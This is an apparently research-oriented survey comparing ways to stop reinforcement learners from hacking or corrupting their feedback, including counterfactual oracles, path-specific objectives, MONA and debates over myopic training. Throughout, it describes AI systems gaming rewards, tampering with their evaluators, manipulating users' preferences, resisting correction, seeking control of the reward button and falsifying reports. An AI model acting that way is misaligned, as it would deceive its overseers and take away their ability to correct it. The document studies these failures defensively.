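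Tomato Watering was the other exception, and it shows why false inputs are harder to deal with. Every tomato looks watered to an agent that has used the bucket, so a simulation based on what the agent sees would give the hack a high score. MCVL avoided the hack only when the researchers supplied a world model that tracked the tomatoes' real state. Hibbard's proposal requires this kind of accurate knowledge, but here the agent didn't have to learn it. The frozen reward model didn't have the supplied world model, so the two methods can't be compared fairly on this task.

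The main experiments on the other tasks also simulated the two policies with the environment's true rules. In Box Moving, a model learned from 50 episodes of random movement worked as well. Whether learned models would be good enough in more complicated environments is unknown. MCVL detected hacks less consistently even when the researchers changed only how the scene looked in Absent Supervisor, by increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten.

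The checks require a lot of computation. With the default gridworld settings, each takes 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps. Checking only surprising rewards kept the total manageable on the robot tasks. Training there took between 1.8 times as long as with the standard algorithm (135 minutes instead of 75 for Reacher) and 4.2 times as long (272 minutes instead of 65 for HalfCheetah). These networks were small, and repeatedly training two copies of a large language model would take much more computation.

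Like decoupled approval, MCVL offers little protection if the agent's first attempt at a hack does lasting damage. It also can't catch a hack that the agent already values. If the boat in the racing game had learned during initial training that hitting blocks is good, its estimator would give a high score to circling to hit more of them.

Errors in the agent's starting data can also become permanent. If the designers found a mistake and began sending corrected rewards, the agent would judge the corrections by its old estimator. A policy that followed them could look worse, and the agent would then discard the corrections just as it discards a hack.

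## Objectives that ignore the agent's influence on its evaluator

A designer can let an agent plan ahead but calculate its reward as though its actions had no effect on its evaluator. Current-reward planning does this by freezing the reward function, which leaves the agent with an outdated goal if people change their minds. Other methods use the judgement the evaluator would have given without the agent's influence, which the designer or the agent has to work out.

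### The counterfactual oracle

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions, though its answers can still affect the world. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an arbitrarily intelligent oracle could earn the maximum reward by escaping, and that at least one answer would get people to release it. They designed a counterfactual oracle that has no reason to give that answer.

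After the oracle answers, a random event determines what happens next. Usually the operators end the episode with a reward of 0 and only then read the answer. Occasionally they hide the answer for good, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which on average rewards the oracle most for giving the expected value of F. If p is the probability of hiding the answer, then

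expected reward = p × E[S(F, o) | hidden].

Changing p scales the expected reward of every answer equally, so the best answer is the same whether p is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. That answer is the value the oracle expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. Persuading readers doesn't increase the oracle's reward, which is always 0 when there are readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on the oracle's predictions. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, two possible predictions compare as follows:

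| Prediction | Profit if people read it | Error if people read it | Error if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

An oracle scored on its published predictions gets its best score by predicting 10.5, which comes true because people believe it. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6 because it gets no reward for answers that people read. Hiding some answers would not be enough by itself. If the operators hid 1% of answers but scored all of them, the best prediction would still be about 10.2.

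The researchers trained a small neural network in this way. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, because publication still changed the profits. The oracle influenced the companies even though it had no incentive to do so.

The choice of p affects how quickly the oracle learns, since it learns only from hidden answers. If it needs 1,000 scored answers and the operators hide 1%, they must ask about 100,000 questions. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but makes the oracle less useful in the meantime. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. The model then has to predict accurately what would happen if nobody read them.

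### Why hiding works better for questions than for actions

A forecast of company profits can be scored even if nobody reads it, because the companies report their profits regardless. But an action has no results to score unless it is carried out. For example, if an assistant proposes to reorganise its user's files and the proposal stays hidden, the files don't change. A machine could carry out the hidden proposal, but the action could then affect the evaluator again.

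Questions about actions have the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.

The method works well for warnings, because people who ask about future risks want to prevent them and so need to know what would happen without the warning. For other questions, the answer can be less useful. *Contest*, a forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, points out that the answer may mean little to its readers because it describes a world they don't live in.

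The designer needs to know very little about how people react to answers. But nobody can be allowed to learn a hidden answer, and the oracle must be unable to manipulate the scoring system. The operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict what will happen once people have read the second answer, which might again be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

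### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies similar reasoning to agents that act. The designer divides the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A user's political views are an example, since there may be no ethical way to rank them. The settings of a reward function are another, because once the agent changes them, the function may no longer penalize the change.

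An action can lead to reward along several causal paths:

action → S → reward

action → Z → reward

action → S → Z → reward

A path-specific objective gives credit only for effects that don't pass through Z. The designer chooses a default action, ā, and estimates how Z would develop after it. The agent then picks the action a with the highest value of

U(a) = E[Σₜ R(Sₜ, Z̄ₜ)].

Here Z̄ₜ is what the delicate state would have been at step t after ā. Sₜ is the robust state that follows from a, calculated as if the delicate state were Z̄ throughout and using the policy the agent currently expects to follow later. Because Z̄ doesn't depend on a, the agent has no control incentive over Z.

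In the three-action example, if the feedback channel is delicate and the default is to leave it alone, Work scores 10, Prepare 7 and Press 6. Writing the script that makes the next step worth 12 still scores 12, because its benefit doesn't pass through the channel.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate Z̄. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. If this is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, or assume that it stays as it is. Current-reward planning takes the third approach by treating the reward function as fixed. Decoupled approval resembles the first, except that the default action is a second draw from the agent's own policy.

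An agent fetching ice cream illustrates the path-specific objective. The long way gives a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way would give a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary RL agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, since it now plans from the new situation.

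However, the objective gives the agent no reason to take care not to knock the person into the river, or to help them out of the water.

### The content-recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built to study recommender systems. It had ten types of user and ten types of article. A system earned a reward of 1 whenever a user clicked on its recommendation. Clicking made users visit more often, and users became more interested in the types of article the system showed them.

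Each system learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the most successful systems replaced the least successful. This selection favoured systems that made their users' tastes more predictable. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, assuming that a company may try to win loyalty through good service but should not try to change what people like. They then calculated the selection score as if preferences had developed without the system's influence.

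Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the natural course slowed the change in preferences by similar amounts. Simulating a trusted policy, here one that recommended articles at random, worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

The new score removed the reward for changing people's preferences, but those preferences continued to drift because an accurate system often shows people the same topic, which makes them like it more. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

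Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, meaning that side effects on the delicate state are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but not when handled at random. User preferences in the simulation were not stable. A real recommender with no incentive to radicalise a user might still do so if the articles that most interested the user also happened to be radicalising. Stability is hard to prove, though a single harmful side effect would disprove it.

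The designer also needs a lot of causal knowledge. They have to decide which variables are delicate, measure them at least partly, and model how they affect everything else. Experiments alone cannot determine the path-specific effects, except those within one time step, because the calculation combines the results of one action with the delicate state that would have followed a different action. A simulator can provide both, but without a simulator the designer needs further assumptions.

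### Learning what to want without steering the lesson

An agent that learns its reward function while acting may try to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career a parent recommends. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, so the child prefers to hear "banker". If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can determine which reward function it learns by choosing which parent to ask.

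Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions can reveal those facts but not change them. If μ is a possible environment and h is everything the agent has done and observed, this means that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The child's learning is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, since asking either one simply reveals what both think.

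A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the agent cannot change the reward function it expects to learn on average, which still allows manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is meant to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it earns reward when its opponent wins. This swap satisfies the condition because the chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, but the program gains from it because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

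Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent maximise the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a reward function written down and sealed in an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever function the envelope contains in an hour can write its own. Doing so doesn't change the agent's objective if it must instead maximise the function that people would have put there had they never turned the agent on.

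The researchers compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one in a small grid, where each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to ask the mother, so they treated her answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learned to do | Standard agent's true return | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then collect the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
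| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and collect the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row shows an agent avoiding a correction it knows it would receive. Until it asks, it gives each career a probability of one half, so the money looks worth 5. The counterfactual agent does not need to ask because it already knows what the mother would have said.

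That knowledge is hard to supply outside a grid world. The designer must define the default policy and what counts as asking a parent, and the agent must be able to infer the parent's answer. Armstrong and colleagues also say that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer must settle much in advance.

### Counterfactual reward functions

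Everitt and colleagues apply this construction to the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent maximises

R(S₁; Θ̃₁) + R(S₂; Θ̃₂) + …,

where Sₜ is the state that actually results from its actions and Θ̃ₜ stands for the reward settings that would have resulted from a safe policy. Suppose the safe policy goes straight to the user and stays there. The user would then correct the settings to favour diamonds, so an agent that understands this collects diamonds. Changing the actual settings gains it nothing.

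The agent may still have an incentive to find out what settings the safe policy would have produced. This is usually helpful, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to get the information. Making the reward function uninfluenceable protects what the agent learns but does not protect the user from such treatment.

The agent may also ignore a genuine correction. Suppose an assistant starts deleting old emails and its user tells it to stop. If the user would never have thought to give this instruction under the safe policy, the counterfactual reward function may not include it. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about its learning process, so that it won't resist people replacing a process that causes trouble.

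Designers can instead treat the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. But they then have to specify how the feedback depends on what the user wants, and the agent cannot check that specification because it never observes the intended reward. The counterfactual method avoids this problem if the agent can learn how people update the reward function and if the same process would operate under the safe policy.

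### Whether preferences have a natural course

All of this is harder when the evaluator is a person whose preferences would have changed anyway. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define the natural course of a person's preferences as what would happen if the AI always chose to do nothing. They compare eight objectives for AI systems, including one that closely resembles the path-specific objective. It maximises

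Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences and beliefs, and R_θ is how they would evaluate events in that state. Each outcome counts according to how the person would probably have judged it at that time without the AI.

The objective works well for Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if the AI turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Showing them is bad according to the preferences Bob would have had without the AI's influence, so the AI doesn't show them to him.

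This objective works badly in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. Without the AI, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. The objective therefore rewards the AI for making him a poet and keeping him one, however unhappy he becomes. The AI gains nothing from changing his preferences, but it changes them by pursuing his original ones.

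Removing a system's incentive to influence users' trust can also remove its incentive to preserve that trust. In one example, a recommender's users initially prefer clickbait to news, then become disillusioned and trust the recommendations less. An ordinary recommender that plans far enough ahead limits clickbait because losing users' trust would reduce its reward. A recommender that scores every recommendation by the preferences users would have had without clickbait doesn't count this loss, so it shows clickbait all the time.

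In the clickbait example, "doing nothing" is also hard to define because a recommender has to recommend something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If showing clickbait were the default instead, users would naturally become disillusioned, and the AI would judge its recommendations by different preferences even though the users and the articles were the same.

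Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, raise the deeper difficulty that there may be no single answer to what a user would have wanted without any influence. They review evidence that people often form preferences while choosing or answering questions, instead of recalling preferences they already had, in which case even asking the question influences the answer. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

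Even a well-defined natural course may be a poor standard. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that could nudge a tired person into becoming energetic, who would then be glad of the nudge. This case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so the objective again favours doing nothing, although many people would want the nudge. A tutor or therapy chatbot is useful largely because it changes what people believe or want. Explicitly forbidding any departure from the natural course is even more restrictive, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples it permits only inaction.

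Carroll and colleagues nevertheless defend using inaction as a baseline for analysis. They argue that designers should be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. Farquhar and colleagues' method doesn't require a natural baseline, because any default that the agent's action cannot affect removes the control incentive. A poor default can still make the agent pursue the wrong things, so choosing a default for a person's preferences is partly a moral decision.

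The choice is easier when the reward function is stored on a separate computer, because the function would naturally stay the same unless an authorised person changed it. Farquhar and colleagues also think stability may be a reasonable assumption for such isolated systems, since an agent doing other work is unlikely to rewrite the code by accident.

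## What approval training does not settle about the learned policy

MONA's incentive theorem describes an agent that pursues the objective its designer wrote down. Training produces a network that has tended to score well, and that network may have other aims. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them. For instance, if developers give a model a "character", that character may lead it to hack even though no reward encouraged it to.

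### Long plans without later rewards

A policy trained one step at a time can still plan over many steps. Language models, for example, are first trained to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Their training text also contains many examples of people planning, bargaining and cheating, and later approval training may not remove what the models learned from them.

MONA is also designed to encourage foresight, since an agent earns more approval if it can work out the long-run consequences of its actions for itself. Carlsmith argues in *Scheming AIs* that short training episodes designed to teach long-term optimisation make a model more likely to form goals that reach beyond the episode. For example, a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes might form the goal of collecting as many as possible with no time limit. Training wouldn't correct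 this as long as both goals led to the same behaviour during those ten minutes.

Suppose the assistant in the three-action example has come to want high ratings in general and can see that Prepare would raise its second rating. If it chooses Prepare during myopic training, the low score still makes Prepare less likely, whatever its motive. The tendency to choose such actions can survive if the overseer scores the first step of a hack as highly as honest work, if the opportunity never comes up in training, or if the assistant knows it is in training and holds back.

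In Farquhar and colleagues' camera experiment, MONA corrected a network's existing habit of blocking the camera. But the network was small, was trained on the same situation repeatedly, and had no representation of being in training.

On Filan's podcast, Lindner agreed that MONA mostly addresses outer misalignment, where training rewards the bad behaviour. In inner misalignment, the model has a bad goal for some other reason and may behave well throughout training.

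### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training makes agents much harder to train without making them clearly safer. Farquhar and colleagues cite this critique as a challenge to the value of myopic optimisation.

Ngo's first point was that approval training demands more of the overseer than ordinary RL. If an assistant sends an email, a myopic overseer has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. In ordinary RL, the overseer can give a score of 0, wait for the reply and then reward the assistant. Similarly, someone training a Go program by approval would have to understand the advantages of each move, while ordinary RL needs only the result of the game.

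Ngo then argued that myopic training doesn't inherently favour short-sighted thinking. Suppose the approval for each action equals the best return available after taking it. An agent trained on that approval benefits from working out the distant consequences of its actions, just as an ordinary RL agent does. Any approval function M can also be converted into a reward function that has the same best policy under ordinary RL:

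R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′).

In the three-action example, the best approval available at the second step is always 5. With γ = 1, the conversion subtracts 5 from each first score and leaves the second score as it is:

| First action | Approval | Converted rewards | Total without interference | Total with interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5 | 0, then 5 | 5 | 5 |
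| Press | 1 | −4, then 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Prepare | 2 | −3, then 5 | 2 | 22 |

Without interference, the totals equal the approval scores, so both kinds of training favour Work. If the agent can corrupt its feedback, ordinary RL favours Prepare, which totals 22, while myopic training still gives Prepare 2. Ngo accepted that the equivalence fails in this case, which approval-based methods are designed for.

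Ngo nevertheless doubted that the difference would matter much in practice. With even basic precautions, an agent would be very unlikely to discover by chance how to alter its training code. If it did tamper with the code, it would do so because it already intended to, and developers need to prevent that intention from forming.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents supports part of this argument, since the agents set out to learn about their scorer. They also got much further than basic precautions should have allowed. Even if an agent starts with that intention, it matters whether training then reinforces the steps that led to a successful attempt, as ordinary RL would.

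### Manipulation through the overseer's forecast

Ngo also argued that an overseer good enough to train a capable agent could be manipulated by its own forecasts. Suppose an agent is writing a bestselling novel, submits it one paragraph at a time, and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, finds the predicted propaganda persuasive and gives the paragraph a higher score. Training then strengthens the planning behind the propaganda, although the agent has written only one harmless paragraph.

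Ngo argued that an overseer who couldn't predict the book in enough detail to be persuaded by it would also be unable to reward other plans that depend on detail. If an agent is building a rocket, for example, the overseer may need to see months in advance why it is making a particular kind of bolt. Ngo thought it unlikely that an overseer could forecast well enough to supervise the rocket but not well enough to recreate the propaganda.

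Defenders of myopic training agreed that it does not necessarily produce a myopic agent, but argued that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in reward. A small mistake in a reward function can make a disastrous plan earn the most reward, whereas an agent trained on approval usually has to get an overseer to approve of the plan's steps. In the boat race, for instance, a person watching would not have approved of going round in circles.

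Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. An overseer that approves of whatever leads to more berries will also approve of gaining resources and influence, since these help the agent collect berries. The defenders of approval training expected the overseer to object when the agent tried to take over the world. Ngo replied that a person who noticed the attempt could also penalise it in ordinary RL.

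Much of the disagreement was about whether people can judge actions without forecasting their results. The defenders pointed out that most people don't work out the consequences before rejecting the idea of killing one person to provide organs for five others. They also hoped that methods such as debate would make the overseer more capable than the agent. Ngo expected that judging unfamiliar strategies would still require predicting their results, and that looking at the actual results would be easier.

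Ngo's argument about cost remains strong, especially for tasks where nobody can tell which early steps are useful. The argument about manipulation is less convincing because reading a forecast of propaganda need not have the same effect as reading the propaganda. Lindner makes a similar point about an agent that might drug its overseer. If a simulation shows the overseer that they will take a chemical and then approve of everything, they are likely to be suspicious, but they may not be if they have already taken it.

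### Finding a hack by accident

Lindner accepts that the best policy under myopic approval could still carry out a multi-step hack. He thinks training is much less likely to find such a policy, because training changes a model in small steps that raise its current score. In his view, Ngo's example starts with a model that already makes long-term plans against its overseer.

Filan replied with a story in which the model has no such plan. An agent makes chemicals for an overseer to evaluate:

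1. By accident, it produces one that is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good.
2. The overseer, who hasn't taken it yet, imagines feeling woozy and giving it a thumbs-up.
3. The overseer treats the imagined thumbs-up as a sign that the agent is on the right track, and approves.
4. Training makes similar chemicals more likely, and slightly more toxic ones earn slightly more approval.

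Lindner's point about small changes doesn't rule out an action that looks good now and also happens to set up a later hack, because each update follows the present score. He had no answer to this scenario, and said the question was how often it would occur.

The overseer in the story knows enough to foresee the high rating but not enough to see what is wrong with it. An overseer who foresaw nothing would have no special reason to approve, and one who understood how the rating would come about would disapprove. Filan therefore suggested that overseers with intermediate knowledge might be the worst. Lindner expected that a person imagining the future would rarely foresee the rating without also seeing the problem, though he agreed that a prediction market could produce this combination.

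Filan offered another case that seems more realistic, in which an agent might set up a company or write a program to pursue some target. The overseer can check that the target is right and correctly predict that the company will meet it, but not how. If the company meets it by doing something harmful, the overseer has approved of the outcome without judging the method. A rule against creating optimisers like these would be hard to apply, since even asking a friend for help is a little like creating one. Lindner said that designers have to avoid this kind of approval, but that his team had no general method for doing so.

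### Reward as a shaping force

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward in policy-gradient training strengthens whatever behaviour led to it and need not become the agent's goal. Both sides of this debate, however, often describe agents as though they wanted reward.

Turner imagines a robot that receives a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. As it does this, its network presumably represents the rubbish, the bin and its own movements, so training strengthens the habits that connect them. Later the robot learns that a button delivers the reward. If it has come to care about tidying up, it has no reason to press the button. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again and tidy less.

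Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Training an agent for high reward doesn't by itself show that it will become one. For example, if reward always accompanies a tidy room during training, an agent that wants tidy rooms will score as well as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their overriding aim.

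A control incentive is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour than it may seem. The tidying robot may never tamper though it can, even if ordinary RL would reward tampering. Turner would keep the button out of reach early in training, because a robot that pressed it while exploring could get into the habit of pressing it before it understood the effect.

But an agent that doesn't care about reward can have another reason to tamper. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, a fellow researcher, who expects such an AI to want control of the reward button so that nobody can use the button to change the AI's values. The AI would resemble the current-reward planner that avoided its user to keep collecting rocks. This motive doesn't depend on the later reward for seizing the button, which is what myopic training removes.

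Christiano was sceptical of Turner's argument. He argued that a model that understands its situation can often score higher by choosing whatever will be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so training should gradually favour models that pursue reward. Byrnes replied that an agent might come to value the task early on, while task and reward still coincided, and then avoid experiences that would change its mind. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible where reward always differs slightly from the task. With human ratings, for example, a model can almost always score slightly higher by thinking about the rater.

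Turner's argument also fits language models less well than the tidying robot, because language models have read about reward before RL begins. They can therefore already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, as Turner later accepted. Under myopic approval, a model that only tried to please its current overseer would behave much as the designer intended, apart from single-step hacks. The danger is that the model might instead learn to pursue high scores in general, including scores that never affected the action it is choosing.

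### What recent experiments suggest

The evidence on whether models pursue what their graders reward comes mainly from kinds of training other than approval training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing what models believed about their graders. Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable test, because the model can act on such a belief without mentioning it.

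They trained two copies of a model on invented papers, articles and textbooks. In one set, graders rewarded a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies used the style:

grader gap = rate when the grader likes it − rate when the grader dislikes it.

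If the first copy used it 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero.

To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. For one style, the gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned the hacking less strongly.

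They then tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as RL went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In one honesty test, the model had to promise not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

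This is good evidence that RL can make a model more responsive to its estimate of its grader's preferences. It doesn't show that rewards from later steps cause the change. A single-step score also comes from a grader whose preferences a model can learn to satisfy, so approval training could have the same effect. The test also doesn't distinguish a model that values high scores for their own sake from one that seeks them to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification, so it leaves part of the dispute between Turner and Christiano open.

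Learning to hack may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model that practises shortcuts can learn to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and that this can lead to deception or hidden intentions. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how learned hacking spreads to other misbehaviour. In 2026 Qi and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained a model on flawed environments and found that its hacking spread mainly to tasks that looked graded.

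*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a possible way to stop hacking from spreading to wider misbehaviour. The study trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending its program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Some versions had first been trained on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

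None of these experiments used approval training, but they make single-step hacks look more serious. Both hacks in *Shallow Beliefs* fit inside one program, so myopic training would reward them too if its score came from the same faulty tests. The model might then learn a general habit of gaming evaluations and later apply it over several steps. If an overseer read the program and marked it down, the hack would go unrewarded and the habit would not start from it. If hacking spreads mainly to tasks that look graded, good behaviour in ordinary conversations would also be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it expects to be scored.

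### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published experiment appears to have trained a capable model myopically and then tested whether it would use a multi-step reward hack in an unfamiliar setting. MONA's language-model experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is far weaker than current models, and tested agents on the same kinds of two-step task they had trained on.

A better test would start with three copies of a capable pretrained model. One would receive no further training. The other two would train on the same tasks and step scores, one with ordinary RL and one with MONA, and none of the training tasks would contain a multi-step hack. Each copy would then face a new task in which an early action, useless for the work, gave it access to the system that scored a later action. The model would need to understand this connection, since otherwise it might avoid the hack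 simply by not noticing it.

If the MONA copy used the hack about as often as the copy without further training, approval training probably left a tendency from pretraining in place. If it used the hack more often, approval training may have taught the model to seek scores. A lower rate would suggest that the model had learned a broader habit of restraint. Comparing the MONA copy with the ordinary RL copy would show how much difference the later rewards made.

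The researchers could also use Højmark and colleagues' method to vary what the models believed about the scoring. Some would believe that only the present action counted, and others that they would benefit from later scores too. If the MONA copy behaved well only under the first belief, its good behavior would depend on what it believed the overseer was scoring.

A model might still behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of severe misalignment, and it has since added tests such as a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An approval-trained model would need similarly unfamiliar tests, including some in which it had good reason to think nobody would notice a hack.

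## The methods compared by assumption, remaining incentive and cost

An ordinary RL agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, including corrupted ones. The alternatives replace these rewards with a prediction, so a designer's choice between them is mostly about whose prediction to trust.

All four approval methods in the table train myopically, which removes the gain from Prepare if an action's score doesn't depend on later feedback. For these methods, the third column lists what else must be true for the agent to gain nothing from Press either.

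| Method | Who supplies the foresight | What must be true for the incentive to vanish | Incentive that remains | Choice in the three-action example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled approval | Overseer | No action can change its own score | Raising the score for the present action | Press |
| Approval before execution | Overseer | The score is final before the action starts | Making a proposal look better than it is | Work |
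| Decoupled approval | Overseer | Corruption raises the scores for all queries equally | Making the overseer favour one kind of action | Work |
| MONA | Overseer | The whole score, including any instantaneous reward, is final before the action takes effect | Raising the score for the present step, by deception or by a hack that fits inside it | Work, or Press if part of the score arrives afterwards |
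| Current-reward planning | Agent | The agent judges every forecast by its present reward function, which it didn't learn from corrupted feedback | Feeding the function false inputs, exploiting its mistakes and, in some versions, resisting correction | Work |
| Path-specific objectives | Agent, with the designer's model of what it should leave alone | The designer treats the whole feedback channel as delicate and can estimate its state without the agent's influence | Influencing anything the designer didn't mark as delicate | Work |

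### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose the overseer misjudges Press and gives it 8 instead of 1. Approval before execution then trains the agent to press the button, since 8 exceeds Work's 5. Decoupled approval does too, because although it still spreads the button's bonus over every query, Press now leads Work by 3 even without the bonus. Coupled approval scores Press at 18, and MONA also trains the agent to press the button, whether the score arrives early or late. Better protection for the feedback channel wouldn't help, because the error is in the overseer's own judgement.

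The planning methods don't specifically guard against this mistake. If the agent's reward function copies the overseer's scores, Press totals 8 + 5 = 13, against 10 for Work. A planner avoids the mistake only if it scores results instead of actions. For example, if the overseer liked the button because they expected it to save time, a planner that scores results and predicts that it won't save time has no reason to press it.

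Approval leaves the overseer some room for error. Under myopic training, the agent prefers Work to Prepare as long as the overseer scores Prepare below 5. An overseer who finds Prepare odd, without recognising it as a hack, would probably score it that low. Under ordinary RL, Prepare brings 25 at the second step whatever the overseer thought of it, so the overseer would have to score it below −15 to bring its total under the 10 for Work.

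Now suppose the overseer judges well, but a current-reward planner learned its reward function from corrupted feedback. If the assistant pressed the button while the designer was collecting that feedback but never tried Prepare, the learned function assigns Press a reward of 11. The planner forecasts totals of 16 for Press, 10 for Work and 7 for Prepare, so it presses the button. If the assistant had also tried Prepare, the planner could choose that instead.

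A path-specific agent might avoid this problem because it calculates rewards as though nobody had touched the channel, but only if the learned function attributes the extra points to the state of the channel rather than to the act of pressing. Approval methods have the same weakness when a model stands in for the overseer. An approval model trained on the same feedback would rate Press at 11 even before anyone had pressed it.

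A planner can also go wrong even with a perfect reward function. If it wrongly predicts that Prepare will make the next action worth 12, it forecasts a total of 14 and chooses Prepare. A path-specific agent depends on the designer to mark the feedback channel as delicate. If the designer forgets, the agent counts the extra 20 points and chooses Prepare.

If the designer merges the two steps into one action and scores it by the total feedback, the agent chooses Prepare again. But an overseer who scores the merged plans in advance gives 10 to Work, 7 to Prepare and 6 to Press, so the agent still chooses Work.

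### Judging actions or judging results

Approval methods need an overseer who can judge whether each action is worth taking, while agent-side planning needs a reward function that scores outcomes correctly and a world model that predicts them.

The planner's advantage is clearest when preparatory work is useful but no overseer sees why, as with the script that makes the next action worth 12. However, not needing approval for each step also lets the planner pursue results that its reward function overrates, whereas under approval a bad plan usually has to score well at every step.

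Uesato and colleagues point out that current-reward planning also relies on decoupling, since the agent tries out its actions inside a learned model, where they can't affect the real reward process.

With a good reward function and world model, agent-side judgement can limit reward hacking while reducing performance only slightly. Opryshko and colleagues tested a version of their box-moving task where the agent could collect the suspicious 5-point reward without giving up the intended task. Their method accepted every such experience and learned the same policy as an agent trained on the intended reward. In three of the four gridworlds it reached strong performance sooner than that agent, perhaps because it rejected the most disruptive experiences early on. However, the researchers could collect clean starting data by removing the hack from a gridworld, which isn't possible with an assistant's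 user.

Approval-based methods work best when judging an action is easier than choosing one. Lindner told Filan that he often recognises a research proposal as a great idea that he wouldn't have had himself, and that such feedback could train an agent to do research much better than he does. If recognising a good action takes as much skill as choosing one, the agent can't become much better than its overseer. A developer might then do just as well by letting the overseer model act.

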